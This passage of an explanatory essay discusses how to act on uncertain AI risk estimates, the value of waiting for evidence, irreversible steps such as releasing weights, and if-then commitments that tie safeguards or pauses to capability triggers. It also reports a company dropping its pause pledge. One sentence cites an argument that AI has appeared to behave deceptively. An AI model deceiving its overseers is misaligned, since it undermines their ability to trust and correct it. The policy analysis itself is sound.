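When people compare many projects and choose the one that looks best, errors in fragile estimates have probably made that project look better than it is. This justifies discounting uncertain estimates, but the right discount depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between the options. One commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* suggested that if one cause is ten times as certain as another, the less certain one should count for a hundredth as much. In a simple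 statistical model, this is right only if the errors in both estimates are much larger than the real differences between causes. If the worse estimate's typical error is about as large as those differences, and the better estimate's is a tenth as large, the less certain cause should count for about half as much.

The threshold also assumes that the only options are to act now or never. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of the loss of 50, and a study next year will show for certain whether it will happen. Waiting for the study avoids an unnecessary measure if the loss isn't coming, but if it is, the results may arrive too late for the measure to prevent it.

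| Cost of the measure | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting if the study arrives in time | Waiting is better if the chance of being too late is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29.4 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 10 | 18 | 44% |

Both measures are worth taking today, but waiting may still be better for the expensive one. Delaying the cheap one makes sense only if it will almost certainly still be possible later. Real studies rarely settle a question completely, so waiting is usually less valuable than the table indicates.

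A step needs stronger evidence if nobody can reverse it when later findings show it was a mistake. A developer can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after publishing them. A pause in training is easier to reverse, although rivals may have caught up by the time training resumes. Irreversibility can also favour early action, because a government that waits until a takeoff is under way may not get another chance to prepare.

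### Commitments triggered by evidence

Decision-makers who disagree about timelines can agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes commitments that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Someone who expects the capability soon would expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away would expect the commitment to require little more than testing in the meantime. Transformer likens this idea to calls for evidence-based policy that match each response to specific evidence.

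Karnofsky's main example is AI that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can safely run the full experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests. If a model answers biology questions badly, it probably couldn't replace an expert adviser. These tests can still mislead, because a model may do better with different prompts or tools, or may have memorised similar questions.

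Testing whether AI can speed up AI research is harder. *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* argues that realistic tests of this ability are difficult to build and would be dangerous. If the AI discovered better algorithms during a test, the developer would be tempted to use them.

People may also recognise the trigger too late, as Anthropic admitted it did with its own acceleration. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show a capability is near.

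A takeoff would require a much larger buffer than steady progress. Suppose safeguards take a year to build and the time horizon doubles every four months. The developer must start work three doublings before the dangerous level, when the horizon is one eighth of that level. If progress becomes twice as fast, the horizon doubles six times in that year, so work must start at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level.

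A trigger that early would cause many false alarms, so it should lead only to measures that take little money or effort. A developer could report to the government at the first trigger, tighten security at a later one and stop training only when the evidence is much stronger. It would have to start early on safeguards that take a long time to build, even though they might prove unnecessary.

Developers might also recognise a trigger and ignore it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI appeared to behave deceptively. Its writer argues that AI has now met or nearly met all of these conditions, so companies should pause. Anyone who chooses triggers afterwards can pick ones that AI has already met, which weakens the argument. But companies that never wrote down their triggers can just as easily claim that AI hasn't met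 any.

Even written commitments can change. In 2024 Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company has since dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky suggests regulators could enforce such commitments, which would make them harder to abandon under competitive pressure. Regulators would still need to see a company's internal data early enough to notice that it had reached the trigger for a pause.
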